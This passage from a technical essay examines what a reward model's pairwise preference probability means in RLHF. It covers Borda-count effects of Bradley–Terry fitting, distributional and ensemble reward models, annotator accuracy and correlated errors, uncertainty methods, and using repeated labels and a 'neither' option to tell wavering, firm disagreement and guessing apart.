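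The proof depends on what happens when training changes a single score. Raising A's score raises its fitted probability against every rival at once. Training keeps raising it while the total of these probabilities is below the total of the true shares, and lowers it when the total is above. At the best fit, therefore,

Σ σ(r_A − r_Y) = Σ (share that prefers A to Y)

where both sums run over all the other responses Y. The right-hand side is A's Borda count. Because a higher score always means a higher total on the left, the order of the scores must match the order of the Borda counts. The fit thus preserves each response's average win rate, but not necessarily the result of any particular comparison. According to Halpern and colleagues' survey, the equation goes back to Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it.

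To see the effect on a probability of 0.6, suppose that 60% of people rank the responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. A's Borda count is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and B's is 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, so B must get the highest score. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted probabilities are as follows.

| Comparison | Share of people | Fitted probability |
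|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The two columns give the same total for each response (1.2 for A, for instance) but differ on every pair. Most people prefer A to both other responses, yet the reward model predicts that most people prefer B to A. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a nearly identical example, except that 90% of people prefer the second response to the third, instead of 100%.

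One can defend B as a compromise winner, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% of people rank A last. The survey describes the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over the strong support of a narrower majority, and reports the standard criticism that it rewards blandness. But B's merit as a compromise doesn't make 0.42 an accurate estimate of the share of people who prefer A to B.

The fitted probability also depends on which other responses annotators saw. Suppose the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from a language model. In the same population, A scores higher than B when C makes up less than a fifth of the draws, and lower when C makes up more. As C goes from very rare to very common, the fitted probability for A over B falls from 0.6 towards zero, even though people's preferences stay the same. Munos and colleagues prove that this dependence arises whenever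 the Bradley–Terry model can't fit the shares exactly. A language model that produces many paraphrases of C has the same effect as one that produces C more often. Munos and colleagues propose training a model that reads both responses together and predicts the preference directly. Its probabilities don't have to come from one score per response, so it can represent any pattern of shares, including cycles.

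Borda counts also give annotators a reason to lie. The 60% who favour A could claim to rank the responses A, C, B, which would move points from B to C. If more than a third of them did, B's count would fall below 1.2 and A would come first. The labels would then understate the share that prefers B to C.

In Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, mostly high-income students. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly improves the chatbot for most users, but some low-income students may never learn how they could afford college.

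If 80% of students prefer the answer that leaves out the grant, and these are the only two answers, the fitted probability is 0.8, equal to the share. But the share gives one student's mild annoyance the same weight as another's lost chance at college, whereas averaging the benefit to each student would favour mentioning the grant.

### Giving each response a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and treats the score as normally distributed. The probability of preferring A to B becomes

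P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. The spread represents disagreement that would remain even with unlimited data.

This extra freedom is enough to fit the 60/40 population almost perfectly. A gets a slightly higher mean than B and C and a very large standard deviation. B and C get small standard deviations, with B's mean just above C's. A then beats each of the others about 60% of the time, and B almost always beats C. But the first version can't fit the three-way cycle, because a response wins a majority against another only if its mean is higher, and A's mean can't be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's all at once.

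The researchers tested the method on data in which annotators had chosen the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful response in the rest. They had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the other criterion, so that a reward model couldn't infer the criterion from the prompt. They then measured how much of the variation in scores the responses explained. The first version's figures were 89% on the helpfulness labels alone, 77% on the harmlessness labels alone and 53% on the mixture. The lower figure for the mixture showed that the method's input lacked something that affected the labels, although the researchers hadn't specified what was missing.

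They also used 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful response in 25.1% of pairs. The distributional models did worse when responses were compared by average score, preferring the harmful one in 30.5% and 32.1% of pairs. When the researchers instead used the 1st percentile of each response's predicted scores, the rates fell to 20.3% and 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness was about two percentage points below the ordinary model's. These results show that recording disagreement can be useful. But the disagreement came from two sets of instructions, and a language model produced half of the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method estimates shares of people.

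### Matching the shares with several reward functions

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with an ensemble of reward functions whose weights add up to 1. The ensemble's probability for A over B is the total weight of the functions that score A higher than B. The size of the reward difference no longer matters, and the prediction doesn't use the sigmoid.

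An ensemble is *ε-pairwise calibrated* if the squared difference between its probability and the true share of annotators, averaged over prompts and pairs of responses, is at most ε. Two functions are enough for perfect calibration in the 60/40 population. One ranks the responses A, B, C and has a weight of 0.6, and the other ranks them B, C, A and has a weight of 0.4. For the three-way cycle, three functions with equal weights are enough.

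The functions need not correspond to real groups of people. If half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if half ranks them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A. The pairwise shares are the same, even though nobody ranks B first in the first population and nobody ranks C first in the second. Halpern and colleagues therefore aim for any ensemble that matches the shares, and acknowledge that one can't infer from it what fraction of people would rank a response first among three or more.

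For a single prompt with m responses, some ensemble of at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 functions always matches the shares exactly. But Halpern and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a matching ensemble, even when given the exact shares. Such an algorithm could be used to tell which sets of shares some population could produce, which would in turn solve a problem already known to be NP-hard.

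Approximate calibration needs few reward functions. Suppose we draw k annotators at random, as in an opinion poll, and give each one's reward function a weight of 1/k. If the true share of people who prefer a response is p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). Some ensemble of k functions must do at least as well as this average, so 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up, are enough to keep the mean squared error within ε. For a typical error of 10 percentage points (ε = 0.01), 25 functions are enough, and for 5 points, 100 are enough, regardless of the population's size. The proof shows that such an ensemble exists but gives no practical way to build it, because nobody can observe an annotator's complete reward function.

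Another theorem concerns functions in the ensemble that could rank responses in ways almost everyone rejects. It limits the total weight of functions that disagree with a random annotator more than β times as often as the best possible function does, plus a margin. The limit is 1/(β − 1), so it falls to a half only when β reaches 3. In a population where the average majority is 63%, even the best function disagrees with a random annotator 37% of the time, and three times that rate would exceed 100%. The theorem therefore offers little protection where people are deeply divided.

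Halpern and colleagues built the ensemble one model at a time. They trained the first model on the fraction of annotators who chose each response, and each later one on the errors that remained, readjusting the weights at every step. They used 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and trained eight models on each of four datasets.

| Dataset | Pairs | Average votes per pair | Average majority |
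|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% |

The votes in PersonalLLM come from ten existing reward models, so its "shares" are not shares of people. The other datasets have few votes per comparison, which limits how precisely anyone can measure the share. If the true share is 0.6 and four people vote, the observed fraction has a standard deviation of about 0.24, so even an ensemble that correctly predicts 0.6 will appear to make errors of that size.

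On prompts held out from training, ensembles of two to four models had a lower squared error than any single reward function that casts one vote per pair could achieve. The gains tapered off at around six models. The models in each ensemble also ranked new responses differently from one another, though they differed least on Reddit TL;DR.

The comparison is less demanding than it sounds because a single function that votes can only predict 0 or 1. If the true share is 0.6, its squared error is at least 0.16, whereas a model that predicts 0.5 has an error of 0.01. Always predicting 0.5 beats the best single voter whenever the average majority is below 75%, as it is in MultiPref and, narrowly, HelpSteer2. An ensemble of two functions with opposite rankings and equal weights would always predict 0.5 without learning anything about the population. The experiment also doesn't compare the ensembles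 with an ordinary reward model, which can predict intermediate probabilities through the sigmoid. The strongest evidence from human votes is therefore the result on Reddit TL;DR, where majorities are large enough that an ensemble can't beat a single voter just by predicting values near 0.5.

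## How confident to be that a response is better

If response A gives the right dose of a medicine and response B gives a dangerous one, A is better even if most annotators choose B. On the confidence reading, annotators' labels are fallible evidence of such facts, and a probability of 0.6 means we should be 60% confident that A is better. This explains why a developer might trust a doctor's label over a layperson's or ask for a second opinion, which would make little sense if labels only recorded what people like.

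This reading can be exactly right when the labels contain neither mistakes nor differences of taste. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on pairs of answers to mathematics problems, and a program labels the correct answer in each pair. If the favoured answer is correct in 60% of the pairs to which the reward model assigns 0.6, someone who knows only the model's output should be 60% confident in that answer. All the uncertainty comes from the model's limited ability to recognise correct answers. When people supply the labels, 0.6 also reflects their mistakes, so it no longer equals the confidence we should have.

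### What "better" refers to

A degree of belief must be about something that can be true or false. The easiest case is when correctness can be checked, such as whether a dose is safe or a program passes its tests. This requires a practical way to check and annotators who are competent to judge. But a correct answer can still be badly explained, and many prompts have no correct answer. A developer can also make "better" checkable by defining it as whatever its own staff would choose. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, OpenAI's researchers did this for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, and tended to turn away annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

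"Better" could instead mean what the annotator would choose after reading both responses carefully, checking their claims and thinking them over. The annotator in an earlier example always picks A after careful reading but usually guesses, so they choose A only 60% of the time. By this standard, A is still certainly better. The standard works only if reflection would lead the annotator to a settled answer, which it may not do for someone who has no view at all. A could also be better for one person and B for another, so labels from different people are evidence about the same fact only if those people would agree after reflection.

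In the most ambitious sense, a response is better regardless of what anyone thinks. Perhaps one of two replies to a grieving person really is kinder. Using this sense requires believing that such facts exist and having a reason to think that annotators detect them more often than chance. Nobody can measure annotators' accuracy directly, because there is no answer key. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* suggests that some people are better placed than others to notice harms, particularly the people a decision affects. A developer who accepts this needs a varied group of annotators, but not necessarily one that matches the population's proportions.

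Facts about a community's standards are a special case. If the question is how many people in a community would find a response offensive, the share of people is the fact being asked about, and annotators may disagree without any of them being mistaken.

### The accuracy of a label

The probability that a label picks the better response is easy to confuse with the probability that A is better given all the evidence. Sun and colleagues, whose derivation for a population appeared in the previous section, also describe annotators as fallible judges of a true score. They assume that

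P(the label picks the better response) = ξ(Δ)

where Δ is the size of the true difference between the scores, and the accuracy function ξ rises with Δ from at least 0.5 to at most 1. Annotators are close to guessing when two responses are nearly equal and become more reliable as the gap widens. In the version that Sun and colleagues use for their calculations, ξ(Δ) = σ(βΔ), where β measures the annotators' ability. For a true difference of 0.405, accuracy is 50% at β = 0, 60% at β = 1 and 77% at β = 3. Someone who knew the true difference would be certain in all three cases that A was better.

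Sun and colleagues also calculate the average accuracy of labels when a language model generates both responses at random and their true scores follow a normal distribution. For β = 1 and a standard deviation of 1, they report that about 67.5% of labels are correct. The figure should be about 72.5%, because the difference between two independent scores has twice the variance of either one. Making either β or the standard deviation 1.4 times as large raises the accuracy to about 78%. A developer can therefore get more accurate labels by finding better annotators or by having them compare more varied responses. In their simulations, they varied β from 0.5 to 10, which gave error rates from 38% down to 5%. They consider this range realistic for human annotators.

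If we know how accurate the labels are, we can convert the probability of a label into confidence. Let a be the accuracy of a label, and c the confidence that A is better, given only the two texts. A label can favour A because A is better and the annotator is right, or because B is better and the annotator is wrong:

P(label favours A) = ac + (1 − a)(1 − c)

Solving for c gives

c = (P(label favours A) + a − 1) / (2a − 1)

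A reward model that predicts labels correctly and assigns 0.6 to A then supports the following levels of confidence.

| Accuracy of labels | Confidence that A is better |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.75 |
| 60% | 1.00 |

If the label probability for A is 0.6, we should be more confident that A is better when the annotators are less accurate. Poor annotators would split almost evenly even on an easy pair, so a 60% tendency towards A is a strong sign when it comes from them. If labels were only 55% accurate, no pair could have a label probability of 0.6. The calculation assumes that accuracy is the same whichever response is better.

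### Adding up the labels

Now suppose that several annotators label the same pair. Before seeing any labels, we consider A and B equally likely to be better, and we know that each label is independently correct 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a label for A multiplies the odds that A is better by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a label for B divides them by 1.5. Labels for A and B cancel in pairs, so only the margin matters. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, apply this rule to people who consult several AI systems. For voters with accuracy p and a margin of d votes, the confidence in the majority's answer is

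1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

| Labels for A | Share for A | Margin | Confidence that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.60 |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 2 | 0.69 |
| 51 of 100 | 51% | 2 | 0.69 |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 20 | 0.9997 |

When 60% of labels favor A, it is seriously doubtful that A is better if there are only ten labels, but almost certain if there are a hundred. As the number of labels grows, the share settles near 60% while the confidence that A is better approaches 1. That confidence equals 0.6 only when A leads by exactly one label.

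The calculation is a version of Condorcet's jury theorem. If independent voters are each right more often than not, their majority is more likely to be right as the group grows. Sasahara and colleagues point out that larger groups are also more likely to look divided. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. A close vote should still lower our confidence. With 14 advisers who are each 70% accurate, the majority is right 93.8% of the time on average, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6.

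Our confidence also depends on the starting odds. If B came from a much stronger language model, we might start with odds of 4 to 1 in its favour. If six out of ten annotators then chose A, we would be only 36% confident that A is better.

When annotators differ in accuracy, their labels should have different weights. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which studies panels of language-model judges, derives these weights. A judge with accuracy p adds ln(p/(1 − p)) to the log-odds of the response it picks, which is 0.405 at 60% accuracy and 2.197 at 90%. Suppose five annotators with 60% accuracy choose A and one expert with 90% accuracy chooses B. Five sixths of the labels favour A, but our confidence in A is only 0.46, because the expert's label narrowly outweighs the other five combined.

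So far we have assumed that we know how accurate each label is. In Sun and colleagues' model, accuracy depends on the true difference between the scores, which we don't know. We can describe our uncertainty about this difference with a posterior, its probability distribution given the data. Suppose the posterior is normal with a mean of 0.405. Our confidence that A is better is the probability that the difference is above zero. The probability that the next label favours A is the sigmoid of the difference, averaged over the posterior.

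| Standard deviation of the posterior | Confidence that A is better | Probability that the next label favours A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The prediction about the next label barely changes, but the confidence that the response is better falls from near certainty to about two in three. An ordinary reward model would output a difference of 0.405 and a probability of 0.6 in both cases. That 0.6 would also be the right confidence only if the standard deviation were about 1.6.

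### When annotators make the same mistake

These calculations treat each label as independent evidence, which is wrong if annotators tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that on nine pairs in ten, 60% of annotators choose the better response, but on the rest, something such as a confident tone misleads them and 60% choose the worse one. We can't tell which pairs are misleading. If sixty of a hundred annotators choose A, we can be almost sure that most annotators favour A, but there is still a one in ten chance that they have been misled. Our confidence that A is better is therefore 0.90 instead of 0.9997, and more labels wouldn't raise it above 0.90. If six of ten annotators choose A, our confidence is 0.65 instead of 0.69.

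We can also measure the damage by asking how many independent votes would be worth as much as the correlated ones. If the errors of N voters have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of votes is

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses an effective number of votes to approximate how often a majority is right:

P(the majority is right) ≈ Φ((p − 0.5) / √(p(1 − p)/n))

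where p is each voter's accuracy and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as before. A hundred independent labels with 60% accuracy produce a correct majority about 98% of the time. With a correlation of only 0.1, they are worth about nine independent labels, and the majority is right about 73% of the time. Even an unlimited number of labels would be worth only ten, which brings the figure to 74%.

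Among language models, the correlation can be much higher. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven model families to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the main test, 100 people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same error patterns. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but would have been right about 99.99% of the time if their errors had been independent.

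The same thing happened when the nine models chose the better of two responses in RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Their votes gave only as much evidence as 2.0 independent votes, and the majority was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single model. Developers who replace human annotators with a panel of language models may therefore get much less evidence than they would from the same number of independent votes.

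Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. This is encouraging, but the estimate can't reveal mistakes that most people make, because Kohli treats the most common human answer as correct. If most people were wrong about an item, Kohli would count the minority as mistaken. To detect these mistakes, a developer needs a source of truth other than the annotators.

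### Reward models that represent uncertainty

A standard reward model's scores don't show how well the data support them. A score difference of 0.405 could be based on thousands of similar comparisons or on none. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes replacing the single score with a probability distribution over scores, mainly so that developers can penalise uncertain rewards when they train a language model.

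Researchers often divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, and remains however much data we collect. In the example above, the spread of the posterior is epistemic uncertainty. The uncertainty about which response a label will favour is aleatoric, because 40% of labels would favour B even if we knew the true difference.

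The most common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble of reward models on the same task, each from a different random starting point, and use the spread of their scores as the measure. If the data strongly constrain the score of a response, the models should agree on it. But a small ensemble measures the spread poorly. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five models, the estimated variance has a typical relative error of 71%. The models may also agree because they have all learned the same mistake, as Kohli's judges did.

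A Bayesian method starts with a probability distribution over the reward model's parameters and updates it with the data. Doing this for a whole language model takes too much computation, so researchers usually apply it only to a small part, such as the last layer, which produces the score. This gives each response's score a mean and a variance. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) adds a random variable for ambiguity in people's preferences, so the model has separate terms for ambiguous labels and uncertain parameters.

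A third group of methods trains a single network to output a distribution over scores. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) have the network predict a mean and a standard deviation for each response's score. The probability that A is preferred to B is the sigmoid of their score difference, averaged over the two distributions. Siththaranjan and colleagues also gave each response a normal distribution in their distributional preference learning, but they interpreted its spread as disagreement that more data would not remove. Sun, Cheng and colleagues use the distributions to measure both uncertainty that more data would reduce and uncertainty that it would not. They define a response's uncertainty as the average overlap between its distribution and those of many other responses.

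They tested this measure by reversing a growing fraction of the training labels, and uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell. They also gave the model unfamiliar material, such as legal questions and Japanese text, and uncertainty was 48% to 110% higher than on ordinary chat. The measure responds to both conflicting labels and unfamiliar responses, so a high value doesn't show which is the cause. Distinguishing ignorance from disagreement requires other data, which the next section discusses. A low value also doesn't show that the model's preferences are correct, because a model trained on labels that were nearly all wrong was about as certain as one trained on labels that were nearly all right.

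*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the normal distribution with probabilities for a fixed set of ratings. The probability of preferring A is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. Unlike a normal distribution, this one can have two peaks, for instance if half of the annotators consider a response excellent and half terrible. But the paper treats a wide distribution both as a sign of low confidence and as a way to represent disagreement among annotators, so a developer who sees a wide distribution for A again can't tell whether more labels would narrow it. The paper's main experiments measure how often the model ranks the preferred response higher, which doesn't test either interpretation of the width.

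### Comparing the methods

*RewardUQ* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich, compares four ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty. It assumes that each response has one fixed true reward and that each label is a biased coin toss, with the probability given by the sigmoid of the reward difference. Because the true rewards are fixed, any uncertainty about them must come from limited data. These assumptions make the problem manageable, but they also mean that a population permanently split 60 to 40 looks the same as a single annotator who picks the same response 60% of the time.

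Each method gives every response a reward r and an uncertainty u, which define an interval from r − ku to r + ku, where the researchers choose the multiplier k. The highest plausible probability that a label favours A comes from the top of A's interval and the bottom of B's, and the lowest comes from the bottom of A's and the top of B's. Suppose A's reward is 0.405, B's is 0, and both intervals extend 0.2 in each direction. A's interval then runs from 0.205 to 0.605 and B's from −0.2 to 0.2, so the probability lies between 0.50 and 0.69. *RewardUQ* classifies a prediction as confident if the two intervals don't overlap, so this prediction counts as confident even though the rewards give A a probability of only 0.6.

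The four methods differ in where the uncertainty comes from:

- **An ensemble of small heads.** Twenty small networks each compute a reward from the internal state of the same frozen language model.
- **An ensemble of adapters.** Eight sets of small adjustments to the language model's own layers each produce a reward.
- **Dropout.** The researchers train a language model directly on preferences and compute rewards from the probabilities it assigns to responses. They do this 20 times, randomly switching off part of the network each time.
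- **A Bayesian linear layer.** A single linear layer computes the reward, and an approximate posterior over its parameters gives the uncertainty.

Reward model scores have no fixed zero, so the spread of scores across an ensemble can overstate uncertainty. Two models could make the same prediction for every comparison while one scores every response 100 points higher than the other, and that gap would look like great uncertainty. The researchers therefore penalise scores that are far from zero.

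They tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 62,000 training comparisons, and also trained on two others with about 77,000 and 273,000. They started from either general-purpose Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork versions with up to 8 billion that had already been trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. They tested the results on RewardBench.

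To compare methods, the researchers combined accuracy and confidence in one number. Let w be the fraction of pairs that a model ranks correctly, C the fraction that it ranks both confidently and correctly, and F the fraction that it ranks confidently but wrongly. The ranking score is

C / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − F / ((1 − w) + 0.2w)

A model with w = 0.8, C = 0.5 and F = 0.05 scores 0.595 − 0.139, or about 0.46. The score rewards intervals that are narrow when the model is right and wide when it is wrong.

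The Bayesian linear layer scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. The Bayesian layer and the small heads both leave the language model unchanged, and they did much better with the Skywork models. With general-purpose models, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which can adjust the language model's internal representation. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

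They also checked calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For two representative models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the average gap was below 0.1 for all four methods. For the upper and lower limits on the probabilities, the average violation was below 0.01. But this second test is easy to pass with wide intervals. A method that gave every pair a range from 0 to 1 would have no violations, which is one reason to report the ranking score as well.

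Readers can't take the intervals at face value as statements of confidence. The researchers set the multiplier k to 2 for the ensemble of small heads and for dropout, but to 0.5 for the Bayesian layer. If that layer's posterior were exactly right, an interval of half a standard deviation in each direction would contain the true reward only 38% of the time. The comparison therefore depends partly on the chosen widths. It also doesn't show whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better language models, because the researchers deliberately left out the stage that trains the language model.

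*RewardUQ* also defines the true reward as whatever generates the labels. If most annotators favour longer responses, that reward includes length, and more labels will narrow the intervals without making the longer response any better.

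## Which data can tell the three readings apart

Suppose annotators compared responses A and B many times and chose A 60% of the time. If the data doesn't record who made each choice, a developer can't tell whether annotators wavered, firmly disagreed with each other, or had no preference and guessed. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that no analysis of such data can distinguish these cases, and they identify two kinds of extra data that can.

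### Three populations that produce the same labels

Response A would win 60% of comparisons in each of these populations:

- In the wavering population, every annotator chooses A 60% of the time.
- In the firm population, 60% of annotators always choose A and 40% always choose B.
- In the guessing population, a fifth of annotators always choose A, and the rest have no preference and choose at random.

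In the guessing population, A's share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If every label comes from a new annotator drawn at random, each label has an independent 60% chance of favoring A in all three populations. Two annotators disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) in each population, and a reward model would learn the same reward difference of 0.405 from any of them.

The individual-choice reading is correct for the wavering population, and the population-share reading is correct for the firm one. Both are wrong for the guessing population, where no annotator chooses A 60% of the time and only 20% of people prefer A.

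Saravanan and colleagues allow each annotator some probability of preferring A, some probability of preferring B, and some probability of preferring neither, which covers ties, refusals and pairs the annotator can't compare. Call the first probability minus the second the annotator's lean. It runs from −1 for someone who always prefers B to 1 for someone who always prefers A. Three quantities then describe a population's response to a pair:

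- Aggregate preference, μ, is the average lean.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of the lean across annotators.
- The neither share, α, is the average probability of preferring neither response.

They assume that annotators who prefer neither response, but have to pick one, toss a fair coin. A then wins with probability (1 + μ)/2, so a win rate of 0.6 means that μ is 0.2. Persistent disagreement is 0 in the wavering population, 0.96 in the firm one and 0.16 in the guessing one. The share of annotators who prefer neither response is 0.8 in the guessing population and 0 in the others.

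Their theorem states that anonymous forced choices determine μ and nothing else. The other two quantities can take any values that satisfy

0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

For a win rate of 0.6, the neither share could be anything up to 0.8, and persistent disagreement could be anything up to 0.96 minus the neither share.

The proof first shows that every population satisfies these limits. An annotator who prefers neither response with probability a has only 1 − a left to divide between A and B, so the absolute value of their lean is at most 1 − a. Averaging over annotators gives the first limit. The square of a number between −1 and 1 is no larger than its absolute value, so the average squared lean is at most 1 − α. Subtracting μ² from both sides of this inequality gives the variance on the left and the second limit on the right.

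The proof then constructs a population for every point inside the limits. If all annotators are identical, τ is zero. If each annotator always prefers A, always prefers B or always prefers neither, τ is at its maximum. Mixing these two populations in the right proportions produces any value of τ in between, without changing μ or α.

No statistical test that uses only anonymous labels can avoid this result. Suppose such a test wrongly reports a firm population 30% of the time when everyone wavers. The labels have the same distribution when everyone is firm, so the test will also report a firm population 30% of the time then, and will be wrong the other 70%. The two error rates add up to 100%, however many labels the test uses.

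### Asking the same annotator again

If asked the same question twice, an annotator in the firm population would never change their answer, while one in the wavering population would change it 48% of the time. In the guessing population, the fifth who prefer A would never change their answer and the others would change it half the time, for an average of 40%.

These figures follow from a general identity. Let p be an annotator's probability of choosing A. If the two answers are independent, this annotator gives different answers with probability 2p(1 − p). Writing E for an average over annotators, the rates of disagreement are

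one annotator asked twice: 2(E[p] − E[p²])

two different annotators: 2(E[p] − E[p]²)

Subtracting the first from the second gives

2(E[p²] − E[p]²) = 2 Var(p) = τ/2

The last step holds because the lean equals 2p − 1, so its variance is four times the variance of p. Persistent disagreement is therefore twice the gap between the two rates. The gap is 0 in the wavering population, 48 percentage points in the firm one and 8 points in the guessing one.

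A single changed answer rules out the firm population. If ten annotators each judge the pair a second time and none changes their answer, the wavering population is nearly ruled out, since it would produce that result only about 0.1% of the time. To distinguish a 40% rate of changed answers from a 48% rate by two standard errors, about 150 annotators would have to judge the pair twice. A developer who can't do this for every pair can repeat many different pairs a few times each. The average gap between the observed rate of change and the rate expected from wavering alone then gives the average persistent disagreement, though not which pairs it comes from.

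The identity requires an annotator's second answer to be independent of the first, given their probability of choosing A. This fails if annotators remember their first answer. Suppose that annotators in the wavering population remember and repeat their first answer half the time. They will then change only 24% of their answers, and the identity will give a persistent disagreement of 0.48 when the true figure is zero.

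A longer interval between repeated labels weakens annotators' memory of their first answers but gives them time to change. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that measured annotators' agreement with themselves. Most of those that gave an interval repeated items within the same session. Two papers compared different intervals, and both found that annotators became less consistent as the interval grew.

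Annotators may also learn. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled the same texts before and after a longer annotation project on techniques of social influence. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The paper notes that perfect agreement would have ruled out any gain in competence. Someone who has learned no longer chooses with the same probability as before. Their changed answers look like wavering, so the identity can understate how much people differ at any one time.

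Psychologists have long argued over whether repeated choices are independent. In the *true-and-error* models that Birnbaum defends, a person makes random errors but can also change their true preference from one block of trials to the next. Researchers can try to separate errors from changes in preference by repeating a pair both within a session and in later sessions, as the larger of the kidney-allocation studies described earlier did.

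Abercrombie and colleagues' own experiment shows how much the correction can matter. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled 200 items twice, two weeks apart, in tasks that included judging whether a text was offensive and whether one sentence followed from another. Two different people disagreed 33.3% of the time, and one person disagreed with their own earlier label 25.8% of the time, about three quarters as often. By the identity, which extends to tasks with more than two labels, persistent differences between people account for only the remaining 7.5 points.

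That proportion may not hold for preference data, because Abercrombie and colleagues chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed and asked participants to classify texts rather than compare responses. Their result is still a reason to doubt that a split vote measures how many people hold each view.

They also hoped that the two rates would help explain why people disagree. If people disagree with each other but each gives the same answer when asked again, the item might be a matter of perspective. If their own answers also change, it might be ambiguous or difficult. Two researchers then classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and a third helped settle their differences. Before that, the two had agreed only slightly better than chance on some tasks, and the final classifications had no significant relationship with the rates of disagreement. Repeating items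 can therefore measure persistent disagreement without explaining its cause.

### Letting annotators choose neither

Repeats can't distinguish someone who wavers between two real preferences from someone who has none. In a fourth population, everyone resembles the careless annotator from an earlier example. They prefer A one time in five and guess the rest of the time. They therefore choose A 60% of the time and change their answers 48% of the time, the same rates as in the wavering population.

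Letting annotators choose neither response separates the fourth population from the wavering one. If annotators do so whenever they have no preference, members of the fourth population will choose neither 80% of the time, and members of the wavering population never will. But this option can't replace repeats, as the table shows.

| Population | Choices when "neither" is allowed (A / B / neither) | One annotator changes a forced choice |
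|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 60% / 40% / 0% | 48% |
| Everyone is firm | 60% / 40% / 0% | 0% |
| A fifth prefer A, the rest guess | 20% / 0% / 80% | 40% |
| Everyone usually guesses | 20% / 0% / 80% | 48% |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeats determine τ, the extra option determines α, and in general a developer needs both to determine all three quantities. They checked this on 360 simulated comparisons of three kinds: mostly noise, substantial persistent disagreement, and a large neither share. A rule based on repeats could identify persistent disagreement but not a large neither share, while a rule based on the extra option did the reverse. Only a rule using both repeats and the extra option reliably sorted the comparisons into the three kinds.

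The simulated data came from the same constructions used in the paper's proofs, so the simulations confirm the algebra but don't test its assumptions about people. They used at most 64 repeats per comparison, whereas the paper's formula would require about 20,000 to guarantee a 95% probability of sorting all 360 comparisons correctly.

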